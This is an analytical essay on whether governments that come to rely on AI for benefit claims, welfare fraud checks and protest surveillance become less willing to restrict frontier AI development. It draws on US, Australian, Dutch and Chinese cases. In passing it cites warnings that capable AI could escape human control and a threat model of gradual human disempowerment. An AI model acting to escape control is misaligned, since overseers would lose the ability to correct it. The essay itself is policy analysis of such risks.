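# Government reliance on AI in crises and the willingness to restrain AI development

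## The argument and the terms it uses

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, scan camera footage, defend computer networks and draft documents. Some of the same governments are deciding whether to restrict AI, because researchers warn that more capable systems could cause great harm through misuse or could escape human control. According to one argument in AI policy, a state under strain from rising benefit claims, unrest and weak budgets comes to rely on AI, and then becomes reluctant to slow the development of stronger systems. Critics of the argument expect instead that a government that uses AI well will understand it better and so be better able to restrain it.

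Several writers have made parts of this argument. In 2025 a commenter on an internet forum objected to a proposal for faster AI adoption in the US government, arguing that policymakers who depend on AI would hurt themselves by restricting its development. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that rivalry between states, cheaper administration and tighter control all give governments reasons to adopt AI, and that these incentives will probably grow. Drago and Laine (2025) compare a state that depends on AI revenue to one that depends on oil revenue, since it would have little reason to invest in its people and strong reasons to invest in AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists society's dependence on AI among the developments that would make restraint politically damaging, and rates that dependence "difficult" to reverse.

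The papers that make this argument all base it on incentives. No study has measured the whole chain, from a crisis through AI adoption and dependence to a government's decision about stronger models. The existing evidence is about individual steps, so each premise needs separate support.

### The four premises

In full, the argument runs:

1. Crises push governments to adopt AI quickly.
2. Fast adoption becomes dependence.
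3. A dependent government is less willing to restrict what it depends on.
4. That unwillingness extends to frontier development, which means the training of AI models more capable than any that exist.

An invented country shows how the steps would connect. Its benefits agency employs 1,000 caseworkers, who each decide 500 claims a year, for a total of 500,000. A recession doubles the claims to a million while a hiring freeze cuts the caseworkers to 900. They can decide only 450,000, so 550,000 households are waiting by the end of the year. Ministers buy an AI system within weeks and skip the usual trial. The system reads each form, checks it against tax records and drafts a decision for a caseworker to approve. Each caseworker now processes 1,700 claims a year, and the backlog begins to shrink.

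Two years later, there are still a million claims. The finance ministry has taken the savings, 600 caseworkers remain, and the agency has retired its old case software. Working by hand at the old rate, 600 people could decide 300,000 claims. The law requires the agency to decide all one million, so it can no longer do without the AI.

An auditor then finds that the system wrongly refuses people with irregular earnings, and recommends switching it off until the supplier repairs it. The minister, who would have agreed before the recession, orders a review and leaves the system on. The following spring, parliament debates a bill to stop companies from training models stronger than today's. The bill would not affect the system the agency already runs, but the minister opposes it because the department has based its plan for the next two years on getting a better model that wrongly refuses fewer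 people.

This sequence of events could fail at several points. An agency short of staff may have nobody free to manage the purchase of an AI system, in which case the crisis delays adoption. The incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe also operate in calm years, and if governments would have adopted AI just as fast without a crisis, the crisis doesn't explain the adoption. Ministers could have kept the 300 caseworkers who left. They could also have responded to their reliance on AI by regulating the supplier more closely. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, supports that last possibility. It compares the few AI systems that many applications may come to depend on with the largest banks, which Britain regulates directly because their failure would spread.

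"Less willing" means less willing than the same government would have been without the dependence, and nobody can observe how willing that would have been. The minister in the story might have opposed the training bill anyway, out of faith in economic growth or fear of a rival country. If so, the agency's reliance on AI made no difference to the vote.

Because the argument needs all four premises, it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose a reader gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. These figures are only an illustration. Even if the argument fails, governments may still be unwilling to restrain AI for reasons unrelated to their own use of it.

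### Dependence, and what it would take to stop

A government depends on AI if stopping its use would make the government fail at a task it must perform. The invented benefits agency depends on AI in this sense, but an agency whose staff draft letters with a chatbot does not, because they could write the letters themselves, more slowly. Frequency of use is a poor guide to dependence. A flood service may run a forecasting model only three days a year and still depend on it if nobody there can predict the river's height any other way.

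An agency is dependent on AI if it lacks fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills and older systems that could do the work with the AI switched off. A tax office has fallback capacity if 300 examiners still decide a share of returns by hand each month. Written emergency procedures do not count if everyone who could follow them has retired.

Let W be the work that an agency must do in a year and F the work that its fallback capacity could do. The agency depends on AI when it gets the work done with AI and F is smaller than W. In the invented case, W is 1,000,000 claims and F is 300,000, a gap of 700,000. A gap of 550,000 existed before the AI, because the caseworkers could decide only 450,000 claims in the recession year. The later loss of staff added the other 150,000. The claim that fast adoption becomes dependence needs qualifying, because a surge in demand can make an agency dependent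 on whatever tool meets it, even if the agency adopts that tool slowly and carefully. Fast adoption widens the gap when it leaves no time to keep some people practised in the manual work.

Exit cost is the money a government would spend, the time it would take and the services that would fail if it stopped using an AI system. To decide a million claims by hand at the old rate, the agency would need 2,000 caseworkers. It would have to hire and train 1,400, and until they were ready, up to 700,000 claims a year would go undecided. The exit cost excludes what the agency spent installing the system, because that money is gone whether the agency stays or leaves. Exit cost is a matter of degree but dependence has a threshold, so a ministry facing a large bill for leaving would not be dependent if it could pay the bill and keep its services running.

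Supplier dependence is reliance on one company's models, as distinct from reliance on the technology, and switching to a rival's models could end it. A police force is dependent in this sense if its software works only with one company's model and it would need nine months to adapt and test another. A force that buys from one company but has already tested a competitor's model, and could switch in a weekend, is not dependent on its supplier.

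Technology dependence means needing capable AI, whoever supplies it. Network defence is the clearest example. AI systems can now discover a huge range of flaws in important software. Cotra (2026), who writes on AI risk, points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that developers have to rely on AI to find and patch these flaws fast enough. An agency that relies on AI in this way will still need it after changing suppliers. A parking office that reads number plates with a large AI model doesn't need capable AI if older plate-reading software would do the job.

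For now, a state can depend heavily on AI without depending much on any one company. In June 2026 Cotra described OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as "fairly interchangeable" and estimated that the leading companies were within a few months of each other. Cotra warns that this could change if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then become a very large gap in capability. Armies and police forces might have to rely on the leading company alone, with no rival good enough to replace it.

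A government can be beholden to AI companies without using their products. Structural power is the influence a business has over government because jobs, investment and tax revenue depend on it, even if it does no lobbying. For example, a finance minister might drop a planned tax on data centres for fear that the companies building them will go abroad. If those companies' lobbyists had persuaded the minister to drop the tax, that would be ordinary influence rather than structural power. Drago and Laine's comparison with oil states concerns structural power, because it is about where the state's money comes from and would apply even to a government that used no AI.

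### Training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training creates the model by having computers feed it enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model without changing its weights, as when the benefits agency puts in a claim form and gets back a draft decision.

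Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs, but a single cluster of only a few can then run it, according to Barnett. A service with millions of users runs many copies, but each copy is small. The weights of the top openly available models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A government could therefore forbid the training of stronger models while still allowing inference on existing ones. After such a ban, the benefits agency would use its existing models to decide claims as before. Anyone who thinks that reliance on AI will stop governments from restricting frontier development has to explain why officials would oppose a rule that takes away nothing they already have.

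### What a government can restrict

Restraint means a government slowing, limiting or stopping AI. It can apply to the government's own use of AI, one supplier, the release of a model, or frontier development. For example, a ban on automated benefit decisions restrains government use, and an order forbidding agencies to buy from a named company restrains a supplier.

An example of restraint on release came in June 2026, when the US federal government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the episode chaotic. Transformer's newsletter article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised officials for using export-control law for a purpose it was not designed for, without a formal testing process, after customers had begun to use the model. The article also said it was hard to tell whether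 officials were motivated by safety or dislike of Anthropic. If the aim was to punish the company, the order was closer to restraint on a supplier, and it reveals little about how the government would treat an equally capable model from a company it liked.

In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for developers of frontier models, which it declined to publish. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the framework as voluntary in name only. A licence of this sort applies to the release of a finished model.

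Two proposals in Congress illustrate the difference between restricting the release of AI models and restraining frontier development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes both proposals, which appeared in the same week. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, restrain frontier development by requiring companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what they put into developing them. Neither proposal is law, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

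The four kinds of restraint would cost the invented benefits agency very different amounts.

| Restraint falls on | What the order forbids | Effect on the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Government use | Deciding claims with AI | Up to 700,000 claims a year go undecided |
| One supplier | Buying from the agency's present supplier | Months of disruption while it moves to a rival's model |
| A model's release | Selling any new model without approval | None, unless the order also withdraws the model it runs |
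| Frontier development | Training any model stronger than today's | None at first; no stronger model in later years |

The minister has a strong reason to resist the first order and, on these figures, hardly any to resist the last. The argument could therefore be right about a government's own use of AI but wrong about frontier development. It extends to frontier development only if something ties the agency's present work to models that do not exist yet. In the story, that was a plan that depended on next year's model. It might instead be a supplier that can keep its prices low only while investors expect stronger products, or criminals abroad who will have better models whether or not the agency does.

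*From Turing to Tomorrow* reports a common objection to regulating frontier AI, that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. But when a government depends on AI, rules on use apply to its own offices, where stopping is most disruptive, while a limit on training first affects a handful of companies. A minister thinking only about next month's benefit payments might therefore find the training limit easier to accept.

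The same differences affect how to interpret governments' actions. A state that cancels one AI company's contracts and signs with a competitor the next week has shown that it can cope with changing suppliers. Its use of AI may not have fallen at all, so the episode is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on the technology. A government's refusal to switch off a benefits system is equally weak evidence that it would refuse to limit AI training, because the two decisions put different things at risk.

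## Rising benefit claims and agencies short of staff

The invented benefits agency bought an AI system because a recession had doubled its claims. No such surge is under way in the United States. In the week to 28 November 2026, 181,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefit, the fewest since May 1969, according to Associated Press' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). Thomas Simons, an economist at the financial firm Jefferies, called the figure "difficult to trust" because seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving. But claims were low before the holiday too. They fell to 187,000 in one week in July, as Ott reported in *US filings for unemployment aid fall to 187,000 last week*, and they have not passed 230,000 in any week this year. The four-week average, which smooths out weekly swings, is now 194,000. Its highest point since the start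 of 2022 was 250,750, in June 2023, as Brown (2026) shows in *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*.

About 1.73 million people were still drawing benefits in the week to 21 November, 44,000 more than a week earlier, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *美国首次申领失业救济人数在假日周降至1960年代以来最低* (2026). The wider job market is also weaker than the count of new claims suggests. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the workforce shrank by about 178,000.

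Companies are laying off few people but also hiring few, which makes it hard for young people to find a first job. Someone who has never worked can't normally claim unemployment insurance, so AI could be closing off entry-level jobs without increasing the number of claims. That would hurt these young people and might push some of them towards other welfare programmes, but it would not overload unemployment offices.

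An AI-driven surge in claims is still only a fear. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that widespread AI-driven unemployment has not materialised and that AI-related job cuts have mostly been in technology. But states are moving AI into their benefit systems even though claims are at their lowest in half a century, so governments evidently don't need a surge to adopt it.

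### The October 2026 benefit bills

Congress is preparing for a surge anyway. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes recent bills, many of which would set up training programmes for workers who lose their jobs. One bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would change unemployment benefits directly. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and three fellow Democrats released the draft on 23 October.

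States now set their own limits on how long benefits last, and the bill would require every state's maximum to be at least 26 weeks. If unemployment reached 8.5%, more than twice today's rate, benefits could last 52 weeks. People the present system doesn't cover, such as gig workers, could claim a new jobseeker's allowance. Workers who lost their jobs to technological change could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained. Blake thinks the bill is unlikely to pass, since Democrats are in the minority in the Senate, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

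If it did become law, it would give state agencies more to do in a downturn, when they already have the most claims. Each claimant could receive benefits for longer. Gig workers often have no employer to confirm their earnings, so their claims take more checking. Officials would also have to decide whether a person had lost their job because of technology, which is hard to establish when a company cuts staff for several reasons. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* lists eligibility among the difficulties of any unemployment programme that covers only job losses from AI, and recommends strengthening the general system instead.

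The bills also give some evidence of how fear of rising claims affects politicians' attitude to the AI industry. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), Wyden released his bill alongside proposals to tax data centre operators and remove some of their tax breaks. In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for displaced workers, financed by a tax on technology companies. A supporter quoted in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) praised the bill for not leaving workers to bear the cost alone. Both senators have responded to the prospect of mass claims by seeking more money from AI companies. However, taxing these companies is not the same as restraining frontier development, and a benefit fund that depends on their taxes could later give Congress a reason to keep them profitable.

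### What AI does in a claim

An unemployment claim goes through several steps, and AI does a different job at each. At intake, the agency collects the claimant's details and answers questions. This step failed in Kansas during the pandemic in 2020. The state's Department of Labor ran on 1970s technology, and calls to its service centre rose from 15,000 to 1.5 million a day, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Kansas has about three million residents, so a large share of those calls must have come from people redialling.

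The state's old system was available only 65% of the time, and staff needed 30 to 40 minutes to resolve a call. The state replaced it with one that runs around the clock and can serve about 90% of people online. Software now transcribes the calls that still come in.

The next step is the identity check, in which a claimant typically photographs a driving licence and then their own face, and software compares the two. Many states adopted this check during the pandemic, when criminals were claiming benefits in stolen names. This kind of face matching is older than today's large AI models and works without them.

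The agency then determines whether the claimant is eligible. It checks their past wages against employers' records and asks the last employer why the job ended. If both sides agree that it was a layoff, fixed rules can settle the claim, but if the employer alleges misconduct, somebody has to weigh the two accounts. The Kansas system decides some claims automatically, which PYMNTS calls "auto-adjudication", and leaves those that need judgement to staff.

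A claimant who is denied benefits can appeal to a hearing officer, who listens to both sides and writes a decision. In 2024, Nevada's employment department hired Google to build a system that reads the hearing transcript and drafts the decision for the officer to check. Officials expected the system to produce in minutes a draft that would take an officer hours. This saves time only if checking the draft is much quicker than writing it, which gives a busy officer a reason to check lightly.

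Software also checks for signs of fraud throughout the process, such as many claims naming the same bank account. In Brazil, some applicants for temporary disability benefit have submitted medical certificates forged with AI, and the government has introduced AI tools to detect them. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) record the case in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*.

Kansas is a good test of whether a crisis makes governments adopt AI quickly. The pandemic exposed the failure of the state's old benefits system, and the state responded by automating, but the new system took 29 months to build. Even if work had begun in March 2020, it would have finished in August 2022, long after the worst of the surge and too late to help with the claims that had prompted the purchase.

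It is harder to tell whether Kansas could now go back. The old system is gone, and it would be a poor fallback anyway because it was down a third of the time. New employees now train for two weeks instead of eight, on software that settles the routine claims, so they have probably not learned to settle those claims by hand. But the shorter training also lets the state bring in temporary workers quickly when claims rise.

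An agency's reliance on AI also depends on what kind of software it uses. If fixed rules decide the routine claims, Kansas relies on automation but not on capable AI. An order to switch off large AI models would then take away its call transcripts and perhaps some online help, but payments would continue. Press accounts tend to call all of this software AI, which makes agencies look more dependent on AI than they may be.

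### AI-written applications

Claims can also rise without any layoffs, because AI makes it easier to apply. Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service, and the surge substantially strains the service. Their definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

The search covered 12 countries and 13 kinds of service in each, from benefits and tax to courts and freedom-of-information requests. A language model with web search listed 2,288 services to investigate. Further rounds of automated research and review followed, and a person approved each case that entered the final dataset. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make applying easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from an official or a reputable outside source that AI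 was involved. 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three tests, and government officials blamed AI in 58 of them.

Only nine of the 84 cases concern benefits and social protection. The largest group, 19 cases, concerns courts and legal services. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of the 84 cases, people used AI to write legally sophisticated text and did the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of AI agents navigating government websites on their own.

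The study cannot measure how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Only 25 of the cases include figures over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The study counts a case only if somebody publicly blamed AI, so it leaves out surges that nobody explained and may include some that officials explained wrongly. The cases are good evidence that officials in many places have seen the same change, but the total of 84 is weak evidence of its size.

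To judge which services are most at risk, Schmitz and colleagues built a matrix with two sides. One side covers how likely a flood is. It considers:

- how capable AI agents are, and how many people can get them;
- how easily an agent can use the service's website or forms;
- how much effort an application used to take, since hard forms have kept many eligible people away;
- how much a successful applicant stands to gain.

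Other factors determine how bad a flood of requests would be. A service copes better if it takes standard forms that software can process and can confirm identities digitally. It copes worse if its budget and entitlement rules are rigid, if the law obliges it to answer every request, or if its budget assumes that many eligible people will never apply. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. The cost of each successful request matters too, because the service may have to keep paying a benefit for years.

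Nobody has yet tested the matrix against real outcomes, but applied to unemployment benefit, it would suggest that new claims are less exposed than appeals. A person can normally have only one claim open at a time, and fills in facts in fixed boxes on a form. An appeal can contain free text of almost any length, writing one used to require some legal knowledge, and the agency must respond to it.

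The study is most useful to the argument about dependence for its account of how governments responded. They can reduce demand by adding friction, such as fees, limits on how often a person may apply, or in-person appointments. They can also raise capacity by hiring staff, redesigning the service or using AI themselves. Friction is by far the fastest to introduce, and Schmitz and colleagues judge from earlier surges that it will usually be enough. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block submissions to a public consultation, and Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, neither of which requires AI.

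So an agency facing a flood of applications has other ways to cope, but governments in the dataset introduced AI tools in 21 cases and added friction in only 14. They responded in some way in 56% of the cases, or about 47, so a little under half of the responses involved AI. Nearly all of those tools handled a single step, such as sorting public comments by sentiment, and an agency could drop such a tool without rebuilding the whole service.

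Welfare agencies also have less freedom than other services to limit their workload by making it harder to apply. Many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications. In-person appointments deter the poorest and least able applicants, who are often the people the benefit is meant for. A cap on the number of applications doesn't help with appeals that are ten times longer than before. Redesigning forms and adding identity checks would avoid many of these problems, but major reforms of that kind can take years. An agency that has not prepared may then find AI the easiest way to add capacity, particularly if it can't hire.

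A surge in claims made with AI tools also gives an agency some reason to support restraints on frontier AI development. If claimants' tools stopped improving, the agency would not have to keep improving its own.

### Staff cuts and fallback capacity

After the AI arrived, 300 caseworkers left the invented agency, which made the agency more dependent on the AI. Staff cuts can have the same effect in a real agency even when demand is flat.

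Standard advice is now to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks what an AI system does before it takes effect. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that this was "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He said the tools would have to do the work and report back.

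Human review guards against errors and keeps some staff practised in making decisions. A reviewer who checks 60 decisions a day still knows how to make one, and could make some by hand if the AI stopped. Staff who see only summary reports gradually lose that knowledge, and new recruits never acquire it. An agency that ends human review to save money also gives up part of its ability to work without the AI, a loss that won't appear in any budget.

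Rojas was talking about computer systems and network security, though, not benefit claims. His department runs the federal food-aid programme, but nothing in his remarks suggests that AI decides who gets food aid without review. He also said that agents should have minimal access, and should run without a person only where the agency has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

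Rojas then called for more regulation of AI. He said he "kind of" disagreed with what he described as the administration's view that AI companies should have free rein, and cited railways and nuclear energy as industries that government had regulated well. If relying on AI made officials reluctant to restrain it, we would expect an official who sees no alternative to AI to oppose regulation. Rojas is only one official and doesn't make national policy. But his position is coherent, because someone who must let software act unsupervised has good reason to want rules for the companies that build it.

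Budget cuts can also slow the adoption of AI. In May 2025 the US Department of Labor cancelled grants that were helping states modernise their unemployment systems. Congress had set the money aside in 2021 for work on fraud and access, but the department said the grants no longer matched its priorities, as Alms (2025) reports in *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states*. A state that loses such a grant may keep its old software for longer, and so keep some ability to work without AI.

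That is a poor fallback if the old software is like the system that failed in Kansas. A state in that position would enter the next recession with no spare staff and no tested replacement, and would have to buy whatever a company could install fastest. The cancelled grants therefore make a careful move to AI less likely and a hurried one more likely. There has not yet been a surge in claims to show whether states would behave this way.

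### Three systems that governments stopped or cut back

Governments have given up automated welfare systems before, and the best-known examples come from Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It began as a pilot in 2015 and went national in 2016, and the budget included large expected savings from it. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office held income by the year, so the scheme divided each person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gave A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the person appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years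 earlier.

The Australian government stopped raising debts on income averaging alone in November 2019, a little over three years after the national launch, and staff went back to seeking proof of a person's earnings first. Days later the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful, with the government's consent. Refunds and a class-action settlement followed, and in 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme. Australia continued to automate, and from late 2020 the benefits agency could also use payroll data that employers reported each payday, which removed much of the need to guess what people had earned.

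Michigan's system, MiDAS, began handling the state's unemployment insurance in October 2013. It also compared records and issued fraud findings, often with no human involvement. The penalty could reach four times the sum in question. The state accused about 40,000 people of fraud in roughly two years. It later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings and reversed 93% of them. After complaints and a federal lawsuit, the agency ended fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and assigned them to staff. Claimants were still seeking compensation in 2022, when the state agreed to pay $20 million.

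But Michigan kept using MiDAS to take claims and pay benefits, including through the pandemic, and chose a contractor to replace it only in 2022. The agency could do without automated accusations of fraud within two years, but it still relied on the rest of the system seven years after that.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error, and sent high-scoring ones to officials for checking. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Separately, the authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, which ruined thousands of families. The highest administrative court abandoned that harsh reading of the law in October 2019. The authority stopped using the model in 2020, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The benefit continued without the model, and a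 separate benefits service took over from the tax authority. A plan to replace the benefit by paying nurseries directly has slipped from 2025 to 2027 and then to 2029.

In all three cases, a government restrained its own use of automation, but only after years of harm and under pressure from courts, claimants or parliament. These cases are evidence against the view that governments can never give up such systems.

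Governments could drop these systems partly because of the kind of work they did. Robodebt raised debts, the Dutch model chose whom to investigate, and the part of MiDAS that Michigan dropped accused people of fraud. A government can do less of that work for a while, at the cost of failing to recover some overpayments. In the earlier formula, the work that had to be done, W, shrank along with the capacity to do it. An agency can't reduce the number of eligible people who apply for benefits in the same way. Michigan kept the part of MiDAS that processed claims.

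The older systems may also have been easier to challenge because they followed fixed rules. Anyone could check the arithmetic of income averaging, and proof that the method was wrong in one case applied to every case that relied on it. A large AI model that drafts decisions may make a different mistake in each one, so one successful appeal would prove little about the next person's claim. The Dutch model, which learned from past cases instead of following rules officials had written, lasted about twice as long as Robodebt. With only three cases, the difference could easily be a coincidence, and secrecy about the Dutch model would have delayed a challenge whatever its design.

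However, automated systems that follow fixed rules can also be hard to stop using. Kansas kept a system that had no AI and had barely changed in five decades, because the state had to pay claims every week and had no other way to pay them. If a court now ruled against automated eligibility decisions there, claims would keep arriving, and the state would need enough trained people to decide them.

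## Unrest and government purchases of surveillance AI

Governments have more choice in how they respond to protests than to benefit claims. An agency must by law decide every claim, but officials facing a crowd can negotiate, send more police or wait for people to go home. They can also buy software that identifies who was there. The best evidence that unrest leads governments to buy AI comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest there with records of what the police bought afterwards.

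The software is facial recognition, which turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and searches a database for a match. Like the identity checks on benefit claims, it is much narrower than the large language models behind today's chatbots.

### The data

The unrest figures come from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands (such as for a change of policy) and threats (such as to boycott). Protests make up only about a quarter of the events in the average prefecture, the level of government below the province.

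Beraja and colleagues measured purchases using 2,997,105 government contracts from a finance ministry database covering 2013 to 2019. They matched the winning bidders against a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition, and found 28,023 contracts with public security bodies. Most of these bodies are clearly security agencies, such as police departments and border control, but the count also includes "smart city" offices. In one contract from 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, nearly the population of the whole province.

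The third source is a government register of software. Chinese companies must register new products and major upgrades, so the register shows how much software each company produced before and after winning a contract.

### Separating cause from coincidence

In their basic comparison, Beraja and colleagues tested whether a prefecture bought more facial recognition than usual after a quarter with more unrest than usual, leaving out changes that affected the whole country at once. They also controlled for local income, population, government revenue and the AI that the police already had. Purchases rose mostly in the quarter after the unrest and only slightly before it, as they would if the police were reacting to events.

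Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A city closing its factories, for example, might have angry workers and also an ambitious new police chief. To address this, the economists used the weather to identify unrest that happened partly by chance.

Suppose people in many Chinese cities are protesting on the same day, but a thunderstorm keeps people indoors in one city while another stays clear. The second city then has more unrest for a reason unrelated to its factories or police chief. If it also buys more facial recognition technology in the next quarter, the unrest is the likely cause.

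The link between weather and unrest is more complicated, because storms can also cause hardship that people protest about. Beraja and colleagues therefore used LASSO, a statistical method that keeps useful predictors and discards the rest, to select from 18 weather measures, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. LASSO gave the most weight to thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.

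This works only if the weather affects purchases solely through unrest. A storm might also wreck cameras, which the police would then replace, but this objection is fairly weak because storms would wreck cameras whether or not other cities were protesting, and the weather on its own did not predict purchases.

### How much unrest raises purchases

In the basic comparison, when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), facial recognition contracts later rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. The weather method gave estimates of 0.35 to 0.38, but these depend partly on how the computer randomly divides the data. Across 100 different divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, so the lower estimates are probably the better guide.

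The effect is small for an ordinary prefecture, which is hard to see when it is expressed in standard deviations. One standard deviation of unrest is about 18 events in a quarter, while the average prefecture had 2.4. One standard deviation of purchases is about 3.5 contracts. At the basic estimate, around 27 more events would lead to one more contract. At the highest weather-based estimate, it would take around 14.

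The police in the average prefecture signed 1.7 of these contracts a quarter. By a rough calculation from the study's averages, unrest in the previous quarter would account for about 5% of them at the basic estimate and 10% at the highest.

This calculation compares places, so it leaves out any fear of unrest that officials felt everywhere at once. Beijing may have promoted surveillance nationwide because it worried about protest in general. Even so, the result supports the first premise only moderately. Crises do push governments to buy AI, but in China they seem to have added to a programme already growing for other reasons, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect.

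The police bought the software at least partly to use it. After unrest they also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the pictures that facial recognition needs.

### Whether the purchases reduce later unrest

Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that usually goes with unrest, and checked whether it led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought a lot of AI than in others. Comparing unrest before and after a purchase would be misleading, because police buy the most where they expect trouble.

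An additional standard deviation of past AI purchases reduced the effect of such weather on protests by about a quarter. Where the police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, the reduction was more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security had no clear effect either, which counts against the idea that well-run places just have both more technology and fewer protests.

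This is the least certain of the study's main results. In two of the four versions of the main test, it is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The data come from news reports, so a protest that journalists were afraid or unable to cover looks the same as one that never happened. The study also can't show whether the software worked through arrests or by frightening people into staying at home. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

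If surveillance AI reduces unrest, a government has a strong reason to keep it. The study also has some evidence on whether governments come to depend on it. One year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. This resembles the benefits agency that let its caseworkers go after adopting AI, because a police force with fewer patrol officers has less to fall back on without the AI. A state that needs fewer officers also relies less on its citizens.

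But a police force can hire fewer people without shrinking. China also has large numbers of auxiliary police, and neighbourhood workers who each keep watch over a few hundred households. Without facial recognition, the police would find fewer people and take longer to do it, but nobody has measured whether they would fail to keep order.

### How contracts speed up the technology

Beraja and colleagues studied companies that won their first contract with a public security body in a prefecture that had recently had more unrest than most. Over the next two years, such a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers such as shops, but this split is approximate because the program that sorted products by customer was right only about 72% of the time.

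Winning any government contract might help a company through good connections or steady income, so the economists compared these companies with others that won contracts from non-security bodies in places with as much unrest. The companies with police contracts still released four to ten more products, depending on the method, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the six versions of the analysis. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, when hardly any facial recognition companies exported.

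Data is a large part of the explanation. A company that runs a city's cameras gets access to far more faces and video than it could collect itself, and can use what it learns in other products. The contract also pays for development that a small company might struggle to afford.

MIT Economics' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes the result as a connected cycle, in which AI that quells dissent also increases the country's capacity to innovate. This cycle could connect a government's present systems to future models, as the fourth premise requires. When the police buy a system, they help pay for the better one they will want in three years. They also help create companies with more products and customers, all of whom would lose something if the state restricted the technology.

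Police contracts signed in quiet places increased commercial software output about as much as those signed after unrest, so a government that buys surveillance AI for ordinary crime, or out of habit, would also speed up the technology's development.

It is less clear that the process works for frontier development. *AI-tocracy* uses the phrase "frontier innovation" for new products in an advanced field, but Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of these were small inventions, and training a frontier model is a different kind of work. Police video is what a facial recognition company needs, but it is much less useful to a company that trains a language model on text and code. Police contracts would also have to be very large to matter to a company that already sells to millions of businesses.

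### Beyond China and facial recognition

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They did not find the same pattern in AI imports from the United States. The link between unrest and purchases therefore isn't limited to Chinese police, but the finding provides little evidence about strong democracies, where courts, elected councils and the press can all obstruct a purchase.

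Neither study measures willingness to regulate. A prefecture that buys facial recognition cannot restrict AI companies nationwide, and *AI-tocracy* contains no data on what the national government allowed or banned. The paper supports the first premise and suggests a mechanism for the fourth, but it provides no evidence for the third, that a dependent government is less willing to restrict what it depends on.

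### China's warnings in 2026

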